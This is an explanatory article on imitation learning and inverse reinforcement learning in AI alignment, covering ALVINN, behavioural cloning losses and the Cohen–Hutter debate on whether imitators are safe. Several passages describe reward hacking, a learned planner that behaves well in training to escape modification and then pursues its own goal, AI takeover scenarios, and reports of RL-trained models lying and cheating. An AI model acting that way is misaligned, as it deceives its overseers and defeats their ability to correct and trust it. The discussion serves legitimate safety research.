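# Learning from human demonstrations in early AI alignment, and why imitators rarely outperformed the people they copied

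## Agents, rewards and demonstrations

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. Roboticists took it up because showing a machine a movement is often easier than programming one. In the 2010s it also drew researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as their users intend. They wanted to convey what people want without having to write it down, and recorded human behaviour looked like a natural way to do that. By 2017 and 2018 several of them had switched to using people's judgements about which of two attempts at a task is better. They argued that demonstrations require experts, and that even a perfect imitator does only as well as the person it copies.

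### The trouble with written goals

The usual way to give a learning machine a goal is to score its behaviour with a number, called the reward, and let it search for behaviour that scores well. An Atari game supplies the score itself, but household chores don't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear how to compute from camera pixels whether the table is clean. A designer can write an approximation, such as a penalty for every visible crumb, but the robot may then find behaviour that scores well without doing what its owner wants.

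*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates such failures with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designer rewards the robot for an environment free of messes, it might cover a mess with something it can't see through, or disable its own vision. If the designer rewards it for each mess it cleans, it could earn the most by making messes to clean, as artint.info's textbook chapter *Social Impact* points out. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the written objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose. They distinguish it from negative side effects, where the objective omits something. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add penalties for knocking over the vase, shorting out a socket and damaging the walls, but there is no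 obvious limit to how many penalties would be needed.

These thought experiments don't show how often competent people get a reward wrong in practice. Answering that question requires defining some terms.

### A car on a track

A toy car on a track of ten sections is a simple example of an agent. The car's *state* is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, namely its section, its distance from the edge and its speed. Many agents receive only an *observation*, such as a camera image, which reveals part of the state. At each time step the car takes an *action*: steer left, steer right or go straight. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In recent work the policy is usually a neural network.

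After each step comes a reward $r_t$, here one point for every section the car completes. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps it may last is the *horizon*, $T$. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, so a car that completes the track earns a return of 10. Since chance enters both the policy and the world, researchers compare policies by their expected return,

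$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

For tasks with no fixed end, researchers multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount* $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a point of reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a point now.

Reinforcement learning methods search by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. The car drives without instructions on how to steer, while the algorithm records the rewards and estimates how good the current policy is. The algorithm then changes the policy to make high-return behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats. This can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience for systems built on large neural networks. Rewards also tend to arrive well after the actions that led to them, so the algorithm has to work out which actions were responsible.

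In supervised learning, a programmer collects pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and an algorithm adjusts a network until its predictions agree with the labels. The programmer hopes the network will also predict well on new photographs of the same sort. Recorded driving can be put in the same form, with the state as input and the driver's action as the label. But the car's steering determines which piece of road it faces a moment later, whereas a guess about one photograph has no influence on which photograph comes next. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists this feedback as one of the differences between imitation and ordinary supervised learning, along with the high cost of each example and physical constraints such as the limits of a robot's joints.

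One more definition does a good deal of work in the theory of imitation. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

The sum is the discounted count of visits to state $s$, and the factor in front divides those visits among the actions. Suppose the count for the first bend is 2.5 and the policy steers left there with probability 0.8. Then "bend, left" has occupancy 2.0 and the other actions share 0.5. Dividing 2.0 by 2.5 recovers the probability 0.8. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) builds on this one-to-one correspondence between policies and valid occupancy measures.

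The expected discounted return is then $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected return under any reward that depends only on states and actions. A copy that matched a driver's occupancy measure exactly would get the same expected return as the driver, even if nobody knew what the driver was trying to do.

### How published rewards fare

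Now suppose the car can crash, and the designer subtracts a penalty for crashing. A car that stays parked earns 0 and one that crashes halfway earns 5 minus the penalty, so with any penalty below 5, crashing halfway earns more than staying parked.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and could run this comparison on nine reward functions. Seven gave the higher return to the car that crashes halfway.

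The two survivors failed a finer test, which looks for the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked come out equal:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the return of a trajectory. On the toy track, a penalty of 15 makes the crash worth −10 and puts the break-even point at $p=0.5$, so the reward favours driving as soon as slightly more than half the trips succeed. Moving the break-even point to one crash per thousand trips takes a penalty of 9,995. None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17. The most cautious of them would still have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

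The designers' choices are partly defensible. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply. A severe penalty can also teach a novice policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can avoid this without misstating the goal, by starting from a better policy or raising the penalty gradually during training. All eight teams that described their process in correspondence with them had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car looked acceptable, which suggests how the errors got in. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, only these manual checks.

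Specialists have misstated a goal that every passenger understands, in a task where progress and collisions are easy to measure. This doesn't prove that a good driving reward is impossible, but a full account of good driving would also have to weigh legality, comfort, fuel and the interests of people outside the car. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) say in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem.

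### Showing, judging, writing

A person who can't write an adequate reward may still know what good behaviour looks like. They can demonstrate it by driving the track while a computer records the states and actions. They can judge the car's attempts, either by scoring each one or by saying which of two is better. Or they can write a reward anyway and treat it as a rough statement of what they want.

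Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all three as evidence about an intended reward $r$ that the machine never sees. In their model the person picks an option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and better options are exponentially more likely:

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

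Here $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that the option stands for, $r$ scores that whole behaviour, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Comparisons, demonstrations and written rewards differ mainly in the set of options the person chooses from. For a comparison, the set contains the two attempts on the screen; for a demonstration, every trajectory the person could have performed; and for a written reward, every reward the person might have written, each standing for the behaviour it would produce.

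Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person is shown two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the second. The robot can infer that the person wants it to avoid the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the robot can infer that the goal matters too, since the alternatives include all the paths that never reach it. One demonstration therefore rules out more candidate rewards than one comparison. However, nobody observes the set of alternatives. If the robot assumes the person could have done things they couldn't, it will mistake a lack of skill for a preference.

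The three also require different abilities. A demonstrator must be able to do the task, which is difficult when the robot has dozens of joints and a body unlike a human's. A judge must be able to recognise a good result, and whoever writes a reward must be able to express the goal as a formula. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, base their proposal on the assumption that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance on yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as finding it.

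These types of feedback overlap. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) has a separate category for corrections, in which a person improves on something the agent has just done, for example by pushing a robot into the right position. A correction is partly a demonstration and partly a judgment. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and needed nine dimensions to classify the feedback they found. The coarse division is enough for the arguments of 2016 to 2018, because the main dispute was between demonstrations and comparisons.

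### Better than which human?

Much of that dispute is about whether an imitator can "exceed human performance", a phrase with at least four meanings. Say a driver records four laps of 60, 62, 64 and 94 seconds, an average of 70. A copy that takes 64 seconds every time beats the demonstrator's average because it avoids the 94-second lap, but it doesn't beat the demonstrator's best lap. Whether it beats a typical person, or the best driver alive, depends on who the demonstrator was.

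The demonstrator need not be a person. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) compare their method with the best demonstration, a stricter standard than the average. In their simulated walking tasks, the demonstrations were the worst runs of partly trained agents, so beating them is evidence about the method but not about how it compares with people.

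The best human scores on Atari games can be far higher than typical ones. Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where random play scores 0% and a standard human baseline scores 100%. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde put human world records for 58 games on that scale and got a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median of roughly 200%. When they set the 100% mark at the world record instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and the agent beat the record in two games.

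Part of that gap might come from time limits, because record holders played for hours while researchers usually stopped agents after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and removed the time limit, but its median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8% of the record. When a later agent passed the ordinary baseline on all 57 standard games, its developers claimed superhuman performance. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejects that claim and proposes comparing agents with world records instead. Later sections specify whether each comparison is with the demonstrator's average, the demonstrator's best, a typical person or the best person.

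### Four positions

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the demonstrator's goal by looking for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, which a reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise. Adversarial imitation, Ho and Ermon's method, trains a policy until a classifier can't tell the policy's states and actions from the demonstrator's. This brings their occupancy measures, the frequencies with which they visit each state and take each action there, closer together. A fourth method is to ask people to compare examples of behaviour and train a reward model, a network that learns to score behaviour from those comparisons.

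Supporters of these methods disagree about whether an imitator can match its demonstrator, let alone do better. In driving, for example, a small steering error can put the car somewhere the demonstrator never went. Leike and colleagues think imitation alone will rarely surpass the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues think the same of standard inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, but they argue that an agent that knew the demonstrator's intentions should in principle be able to do better. It is uncertain whether behaviour reveals those intentions well enough, since a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Supporters also have to consider expense. An hour of an expert's time costs more than an hour of a layperson's, but a method that uses experts may need far fewer hours. Leike and colleagues said it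 was unclear whether imitation needed more or less data than reward modelling.

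## The case for copying human actions directly

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's actions, so it needs no reward or trial and error. Some alignment researchers also expect the trained system to be unusually safe, because a system that does only what a person would do won't cover up messes to earn a reward.

### The loss

Suppose a computer has recorded $N$ moments of a driver's laps on the toy track, each a pair of state $s_i$ and action $a_i$. The network has a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and turns each state into a probability for every action. Training looks for the parameters that minimise

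$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i).$$

Researchers call this kind of quantity a *loss*. Lowering this loss means raising the average log-probability that the network assigns to what the driver did.

Training starts from random parameters. The software feeds the network a batch of recorded states and checks how much probability the network gave each recorded action. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how each parameter affects the loss, and the software moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through the recording, the programmer stops training when predictions on laps held back from training no longer improve.

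Suppose that at a bend, the network gives probability 0.5 to steering left, 0.3 to going straight and 0.2 to steering right, and the recording shows that the driver steered left. The software gets these probabilities by exponentiating and normalising a raw score for each action. In a training step, the software should lower the loss by raising the score for "left" in proportion to 0.5 (one minus its probability) and lowering the other two in proportion to their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2. If the scores move by exactly those amounts, the probabilities become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. In practice, the software changes the parameters that produce the scores, so the network's predictions for similar bends shift too.

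Drivers don't always make the same choice in the same situation. Suppose a driver steered left on eight of ten visits to a bend and went straight on the other two. The average loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the network gives "left" a probability of 0.8. It rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.93 at 0.99. Cloning therefore trains the network to match the driver's whole mix of choices, including the bad ones.

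A network that matched the driver's action probabilities in every state would also match the driver's occupancy measure, and therefore earn the same expected return. Real networks match these probabilities only approximately, and small mistakes can compound by taking the car into situations missing from the recording.

The same loss works for continuous actions such as steering angles. If the network predicts the mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ of a Gaussian with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, then $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ equals $(a-\mu_\theta(s))^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so cloning becomes least-squares curve fitting.

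### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), an early driving network, to steer a modified Chevy van. It is a standard example of behavioural cloning, although the first version didn't learn from a human driver. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) judged real road images too hard to collect because the network would need to see roads under many conditions, and changing the camera's angle would mean collecting a new set. His software instead drew 1,200 artificial road scenes and calculated the correct turn for each.

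ALVINN's network had 1,217 inputs, made up of a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, an 8-by-32 reading from a laser range finder, and one signal for whether the road had just looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. The inputs fed 29 intermediate units, and 45 of the outputs represented turns ranging from sharp left to sharp right. ALVINN steered the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. The university's best hand-written vision program was about as accurate and drove twice as fast, but it had taken months to develop, while ALVINN had trained in half an hour.

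The next version, described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned from a human driver. Pomerleau removed the range finder and shrank the network to 960 camera inputs, five intermediate units and 30 outputs. While a person drove, the software used each camera image as the input and the person's steering direction at that moment as the label.

The label was a "hill" of activation spread over neighbouring outputs. An output $d$ places away from the driver's direction had a target of $e^{-d^2/10}$, so close alternatives counted as nearly right. To steer, the software took the centre of the hill around the most active output. Pomerleau used a hill because slightly different views of a road call for slightly different steering. If only one output could be correct, a small shift in the image would require the network to switch one unit off and another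 on. Pomerleau describes the hill as a probability density for the correct direction, so the scheme is closely related to the log-probability loss, though not identical.

Copying a competent driver posed two potential problems. First, the driver stayed in the middle of the road, so the network got no examples of how to return to it. Pomerleau had warned in 1989 that a network trained on real driving would need examples of recovery as well as of accurate driving. Second, on a long straight road the network would receive many similar images in a row, and it could forget what it had learned about bends and learn to steer straight ahead everywhere.

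Pomerleau solved the recovery problem by altering the images. For each camera frame, the software made 14 more that showed how the road would look if the van were further left or right, in steps of 25 centimetres up to 1.75 metres each way. It moved nearby parts of the picture more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It also corrected the steering label, so that a view from too far left was paired with a turn to the right.

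To limit repetition in its training data, the software kept a pool of 200 road scenes. Each new frame and its 14 variants replaced the ten scenes that the network already predicted best and five chosen at random. The random replacements removed scenes in which the driver had steered badly. These would otherwise have accumulated, because the network could never learn to predict them. After each replacement, the software made one training pass through the pool.

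ALVINN needed about 50 rounds of training, which took five minutes on a workstation of the time while a person drove at about four miles an hour. It could then drive parts of the road it had never seen, at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. It handled a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, with separate training for each, for up to half a mile at a time. Ernst Dickmanns's hand-built system reached 60 miles an hour on German motorways, but it relied on features such as lane markings that its programmers had chosen in advance.

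ALVINN's driver supplied about 50 frames, and Pomerleau's software turned them into about 750 examples. Fourteen of every 15 showed the van where the driver had not put it, labelled with a calculated steering direction. This worked because a road's geometry is simple enough that software can calculate how the road looks from a metre to the left and which way to turn from there. There is no comparable formula for a task such as rescuing half-burnt eggs. ALVINN is good evidence that a few minutes of human behaviour can teach a useful skill, but it also relied on the calculated examples.

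### Labellers and writers

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, thought most machine learning work in the 2010s was imitation, though few people in the field described it that way. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) gives several examples: object recognition systems copy the people who label photographs, translation systems copy translators, and voice transcription systems copy transcribers. Reinforcement learning and game-playing were exceptions, although a recent Go program had learned by copying experts. Christiano thought alignment researchers paid so much attention to the exceptions that they could overlook how common imitation was. If imitation methods ran into trouble at larger scale, he expected them to stop working and be replaced, not to become dangerous.

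This shows that copying human judgements can work across many tasks and very large datasets. It is weaker evidence that copying works for driving or housework, where each action affects what comes next.

Language models are a closer match, because everything they write becomes part of what they have to continue. A developer can take a network that already predicts text and train it further, or *fine-tune* it, on questions paired with answers that people have written. The software cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the question $x$ together with the answer so far, $y_{<t}$, and the action is the next token, $y_t$. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its $n$ tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

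$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

The behavioural cloning loss is the negative log probability of each token, averaged over all the tokens in all the answers, with each token treated as one demonstrated action. For example, suppose someone answers a question about the capital of France with the three tokens "It is Paris", and the network gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. The loss is the average of 0.92, 0.11 and 0.22, or about 0.41. The 0.9 is the probability of "is" after the writer's "It", even if the network would have started with a different word. The network therefore always continues a human's text in training, but has to continue its own in use. Similarly, in training, ALVINN always saw the road from positions that Pomerleau or the driver had chosen.

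Cohen and Hutter (2025) also describe imitation in these terms in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, and give the next word a person writes as an example of an action. The loss also applies to a language model's original training on internet text, although hardly anyone wrote that text to demonstrate how an assistant should behave. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes calls the process a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that a network trained on text where the next letter is "a" will output "a" in the same context, whereas a person can watch someone join a queue and feel no urge to join it. Byrnes thinks this process is much of the reason language models were generally pleasant.

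### The copycat

Christiano gave the safety case its simplest form in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagined a "copycat" that works out what its user would do in its situation and does the same. The main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For instance, it won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

Christiano first answered some obvious objections to the proposal. A person is never in a robot's situation, but they could operate the robot by remote control, which would give them the same choice of actions. They would know things the robot doesn't, but the robot could still predict their actions as well as its sensors allow. Because they might be bad at moving a robot's joints, Christiano suggested giving them a simpler AI to handle basic movements and training the next AI to copy the person and the simpler AI together. Another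 objection was that predicting people is a roundabout way to solve problems. He replied that a predictor can use ordinary AI techniques, such as running a planning algorithm to predict which plan a person will choose.

Imitating people avoids the risk of writing a flawed reward. A cleaning robot that maximises a flawed reward becomes more likely to find the flaw as it gets better at searching, whereas an imitator becomes more like its user as its predictions improve. Leike and colleagues preferred reward modelling, but accepted in 2018 that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should itself be aligned. They considered the limit to human performance a reason to look elsewhere, while supporters of imitation see that limit as the source of its safety.

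Supporters of imitation also think an agent with ordinary human abilities could be very useful. *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them text, pictures and video, and recording every keystroke they make in response. A network would learn the group's behaviour, and its developers would then freeze it so that it couldn't drift. They could run many copies, each working much faster than a person thinks. The post suggests that these copies might be enough to prevent anyone from building a more dangerous AI.

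Cole Wyeth (2025) argues in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that any AI aligned with a person needs a detailed model of what that person values and must also care about what the model represents. Wyeth considers the second part surprisingly hard to get right. An imitator needs only the model, because running a model of a person already produces behaviour that serves the person's values. However, the copy must stay faithful in unfamiliar circumstances and over long periods, which Wyeth says "really is hard".

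Imperfect fidelity is also why Christiano gave up on the simple copycat, since a robot that can't match a person exactly may copy the person's failures more easily than their successes. Low training loss alone doesn't guarantee that a copy will never do something its user would never do. A copy might choose as its user would 9,999 times in 10,000 and otherwise do something the user would never do. Its average loss would be only about 0.0001 higher than a perfect copy's, which nobody would notice in training. Yet over 10,000 decisions, it would have a 63% chance of at least one such lapse. If these lapses are clumsy turns of the wheel, the copycat is still fairly safe. Since 2019, the debate has been about whether they could be much worse.

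### Could an imitator learn to scheme?

David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that imitators could develop goals of their own. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible network that favours simple explanations should learn something close to that planning process when trained to predict those decisions. It probably won't learn the process exactly, and it may end up planning towards other ends. Such a planner is likely to have *instrumental goals*, such as money or control, that help with almost any aim. Alignment researchers call a learned planner of this kind a mesa-optimiser.

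Krueger's example was a person who plans only a limited distance ahead. A network trained to copy that person might infer the planning process without the limit. Suppose a driver thinks ten seconds ahead. If no recorded decision depended on anything later than that, a network that planned without limit would predict the recording just as well, and "plan ahead" is a simpler rule than "plan ahead for ten seconds". Krueger was tentative about this argument. He allowed that errors in copying might be harmless and that designers might restrict the network to forms that can't plan, and he said he was significantly uncertain how much the problem mattered.

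Cohen and Hutter give the most thorough defence of imitation in a paper that circulated as a preprint in 2024. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. Taking control and letting everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, so an advanced imitator should not do it. They conclude that anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction needs to give a careful argument, and they rebut six attempts, including Krueger's.

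As Cohen and Hutter present it, Krueger's argument is that "accomplish X" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so the network learns the simpler one, and the surest way to accomplish almost anything is to take over the world first. They reply that a network has to fit its whole dataset, and it would be odd for it to model people as acting like people in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few. Nobody in the data has ever taken over the world to make sure of achieving a goal, and even agonising for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from that.

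Krueger had already received a version of this reply in the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*, where he wrote that he feared superhuman planning because most reasonable measures of simplicity would favour it over human planning. Another participant answered that the data would rule out that hypothesis at once, since the recorded people never act as a superhuman planner would. Krueger called this "a very good argument", but doubted that neural networks rule out hypotheses so neatly, since they seem to learn in jumps. A network might learn to plan before it learned the human restrictions on planning, and it would be dangerous during the period in between.

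A half-finished planner that appears during training is less alarming than it sounds, at least in behavioural cloning, because a network learning from recordings isn't controlling anything yet. It could do damage only if developers put the network to use too early, or if the planner somehow survived the rest of training.

Cohen and Hutter adapted another of the six arguments from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on reinforcement learning. The argument is that a planner could arise inside the network, work out that it is in training, and imitate people well so that training leaves it alone, then pursue its own goal once in use. Cohen and Hutter object that the imitation task doesn't require the planner to believe that the world continues after the next update to its parameters. They add that the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever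 part of the network actually predicts people. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should replace the planner with something simpler. They call this grounds for grave doubt but not a knockdown argument, since it depends on how future networks are built.

Cohen and Hutter's point about the planner's beliefs seems less secure for language models, whose training text includes many descriptions of how developers train and release such models. They would answer that knowing about the world is different from modelling how one's own outputs affect it, and that training rewards only knowledge of the world. Neither side tested this empirical claim in the exchange.

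Two more of the arguments involve a goal-seeking part inside the imitator. In one, the part that decides what to think about takes over the world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that all its past choices have affected only the computation it belongs to, so the simplest model of its situation includes nothing outside that computation. In the other, a network that can simulate human planning contains a planner, which finds that control over people would serve its ends. They reply that the planner only has to plan as well as people do, and that computing a plan, such as one to send an email, doesn't carry it out.

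In the remaining two, the imitator is wrong about where its data came from. It might treat its data as a story about an AI that conquers the world and write the next line. But it would write what a human author would, and no human author knows a plan that works. In a stranger scenario that Christiano considered possible, the imitator might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data and will slip in a well-timed false prediction. Cohen and Hutter think a predictor would favor the same hypothesis without the beings, because it is simpler.

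### What the safety claim assumes

Krueger assumes that the network's errors affect the aims or limits of the planning it learns, and that the data doesn't correct them before anyone uses the network. Cohen and Hutter assume that the imitator stays humanlike in situations unlike any in its data, that the people it copies are reasonably benign, and that the finished system remains an imitator. Critics have challenged all three.

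When Vasco Grilo (2024) shared the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett accepted its conclusion but thought the basic argument was weak. He wrote that people have never had the power to take over the world, so the fact that they haven't done it doesn't show how they would act if they could. Without data on what a person does with that much power, nobody knows what a faithful copy would do. Barnett thought imitators were probably safe for a different reason, which was that they wouldn't become powerful enough. Grilo replied that most people lose interest in more wealth long before they could threaten everyone else, and that a good copy would share this trait. Barnett said he would be surprised if fewer than one in ten people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance.

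Barnett's objection undermines the first half of the basic argument, that taking control would be unlike a human. It does little to undermine the second half, since he was "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people wouldn't want to cause extinction. A copy could still behave like a human tyrant.

Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people do want mass death and that someone could train an imitator on them. Grilo answered that such groups won't be able to afford the most powerful models. That may be true, but his answer depends on who has money, and the argument for imitation was supposed to rest on what imitators are like.

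The third assumption may be the hardest to keep. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless by default, but he makes an exception for imitators because the people they copy mostly aren't ruthless. But he thinks developers will want abilities far beyond the human record, and will get them by selecting for results instead of resemblance to humans. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argued that developers had already begun to do this by training language models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He cited reports from heavy users that those models lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

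Cohen and Hutter agree that training for results is dangerous. They think long-term planning agents could plausibly cause extinction, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. A developer might try to combine the two approaches by training an imitator for reward while penalising it for straying too far from its original behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) examined this method, which they said every leading language model used. They concluded that the penalty can't be relied on to prevent undesired behaviour when the original policy is a predictor of the kind they analysed.

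## The case for inferring the goal behind the behaviour

Behavioural cloning copies a driver's actions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal behind them. A machine that inferred that goal correctly could plan its own way to achieve it, even on roads the driver had never seen.

### A shorter description of the task

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. He thought solving it could lead to computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to write by hand. He also argued that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a policy does, as Arora and Doshi (2018) explain in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

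Suppose rain makes the toy track slippery. A policy that steers ten degrees left at the first bend now puts the car in the gravel, and there is no simple way to correct it. The reward, a point for each section completed, is still right, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can use it to find a policy for the wet track. If someone adds an eleventh section, the reward needs at most a small extension. However, this argument assumes that the machine has the driver's true reward. A reward inferred from dry-weather driving helps in the rain only if the inference was right about the things that rain changes.

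Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In an early application that drew attention to the field, researchers used recordings to infer a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used reinforcement learning on the inferred reward to teach a real helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

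### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the machine knows the driver's whole policy and how every action changes the state, and the reward depends only on the state. They numbered the actions so that the driver's choice in every state is $a_1$. $R$ is a column of rewards, one per state, and $P_a$ is the table of probabilities of moving between states under action $a$.

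Under the driver's policy, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the car goes next, so $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$. Solving for $V$ gives $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The driver's policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average. The reward of the current state doesn't affect this test, because the car collects it whatever the driver does next. In the notation of The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the condition for every other action $a$ is

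$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0,$$

where the last symbol means that every entry is at least zero. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) extends the condition to rewards that depend on the action as well.

In a simple example, a car has only two states, road and gravel. From either one, steering well leads to the road and steering badly to the gravel. If the driver always steers well, the condition reduces to $R_{\text{road}}\ge R_{\text{gravel}}$. Rewards of 1 and −1 satisfy it, and so do 1,000 and 999.

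Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the condition, because its left side is zero for any policy in any environment when $R$ is zero everywhere. Every way of driving then earns nothing, so all of them are optimal, including the one the machine observed. Requiring the driver's policy to be the *only* optimal one excludes this solution, but rewards of 0.001 and 0 still pass, as Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Russell had already noticed in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer. They add that perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't help.

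Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward that makes the driver's actions look best by the widest margin. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the driver's policy afterwards. Among the rewards that satisfy the condition, their method looks for the one that maximises

$$\sum_{s}\Big[Q(s,a_1)-\max_{a\neq a_1}Q(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum_s |R(s)|.$$

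The bracketed term is the gap in value between the driver's action and the next best one. Doubling every reward would double this gap, so Ng and Russell also capped the size of each reward. The last term favours simple rewards that are zero in most states, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect. The problem can be solved efficiently by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

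With a cap of 1 and a discount of 0.9, the gaps in the two-state example add up to $1.8(R_{\text{road}}-R_{\text{gravel}})$. The method returns 1 for road and −1 for gravel if $\lambda$ is below 1.8, and zero for both if it is above. Ng and Russell identified a threshold of this kind for the general case, and it makes sense to set $\lambda$ just below it. But the values 1 and −1 come from the cap, so they don't show how strongly the driver prefers the road. A driver who hates gravel would steer the same way as one who only slightly prefers the road. The margin rule picks a useful reward from the many that fit the behaviour, which may not be the driver's own.

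### Matching the driver's averages

Four years later, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng found a way to do without that guarantee. They started from a list of what a reward for good driving would depend on, such as collisions, lane and distance from other cars.

Each item on the list is a *feature*, a number between 0 and 1 that a computer can calculate from the state. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R^*(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values and $w^*$ the unknown weights. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals it collects of each feature:

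$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\right].$$

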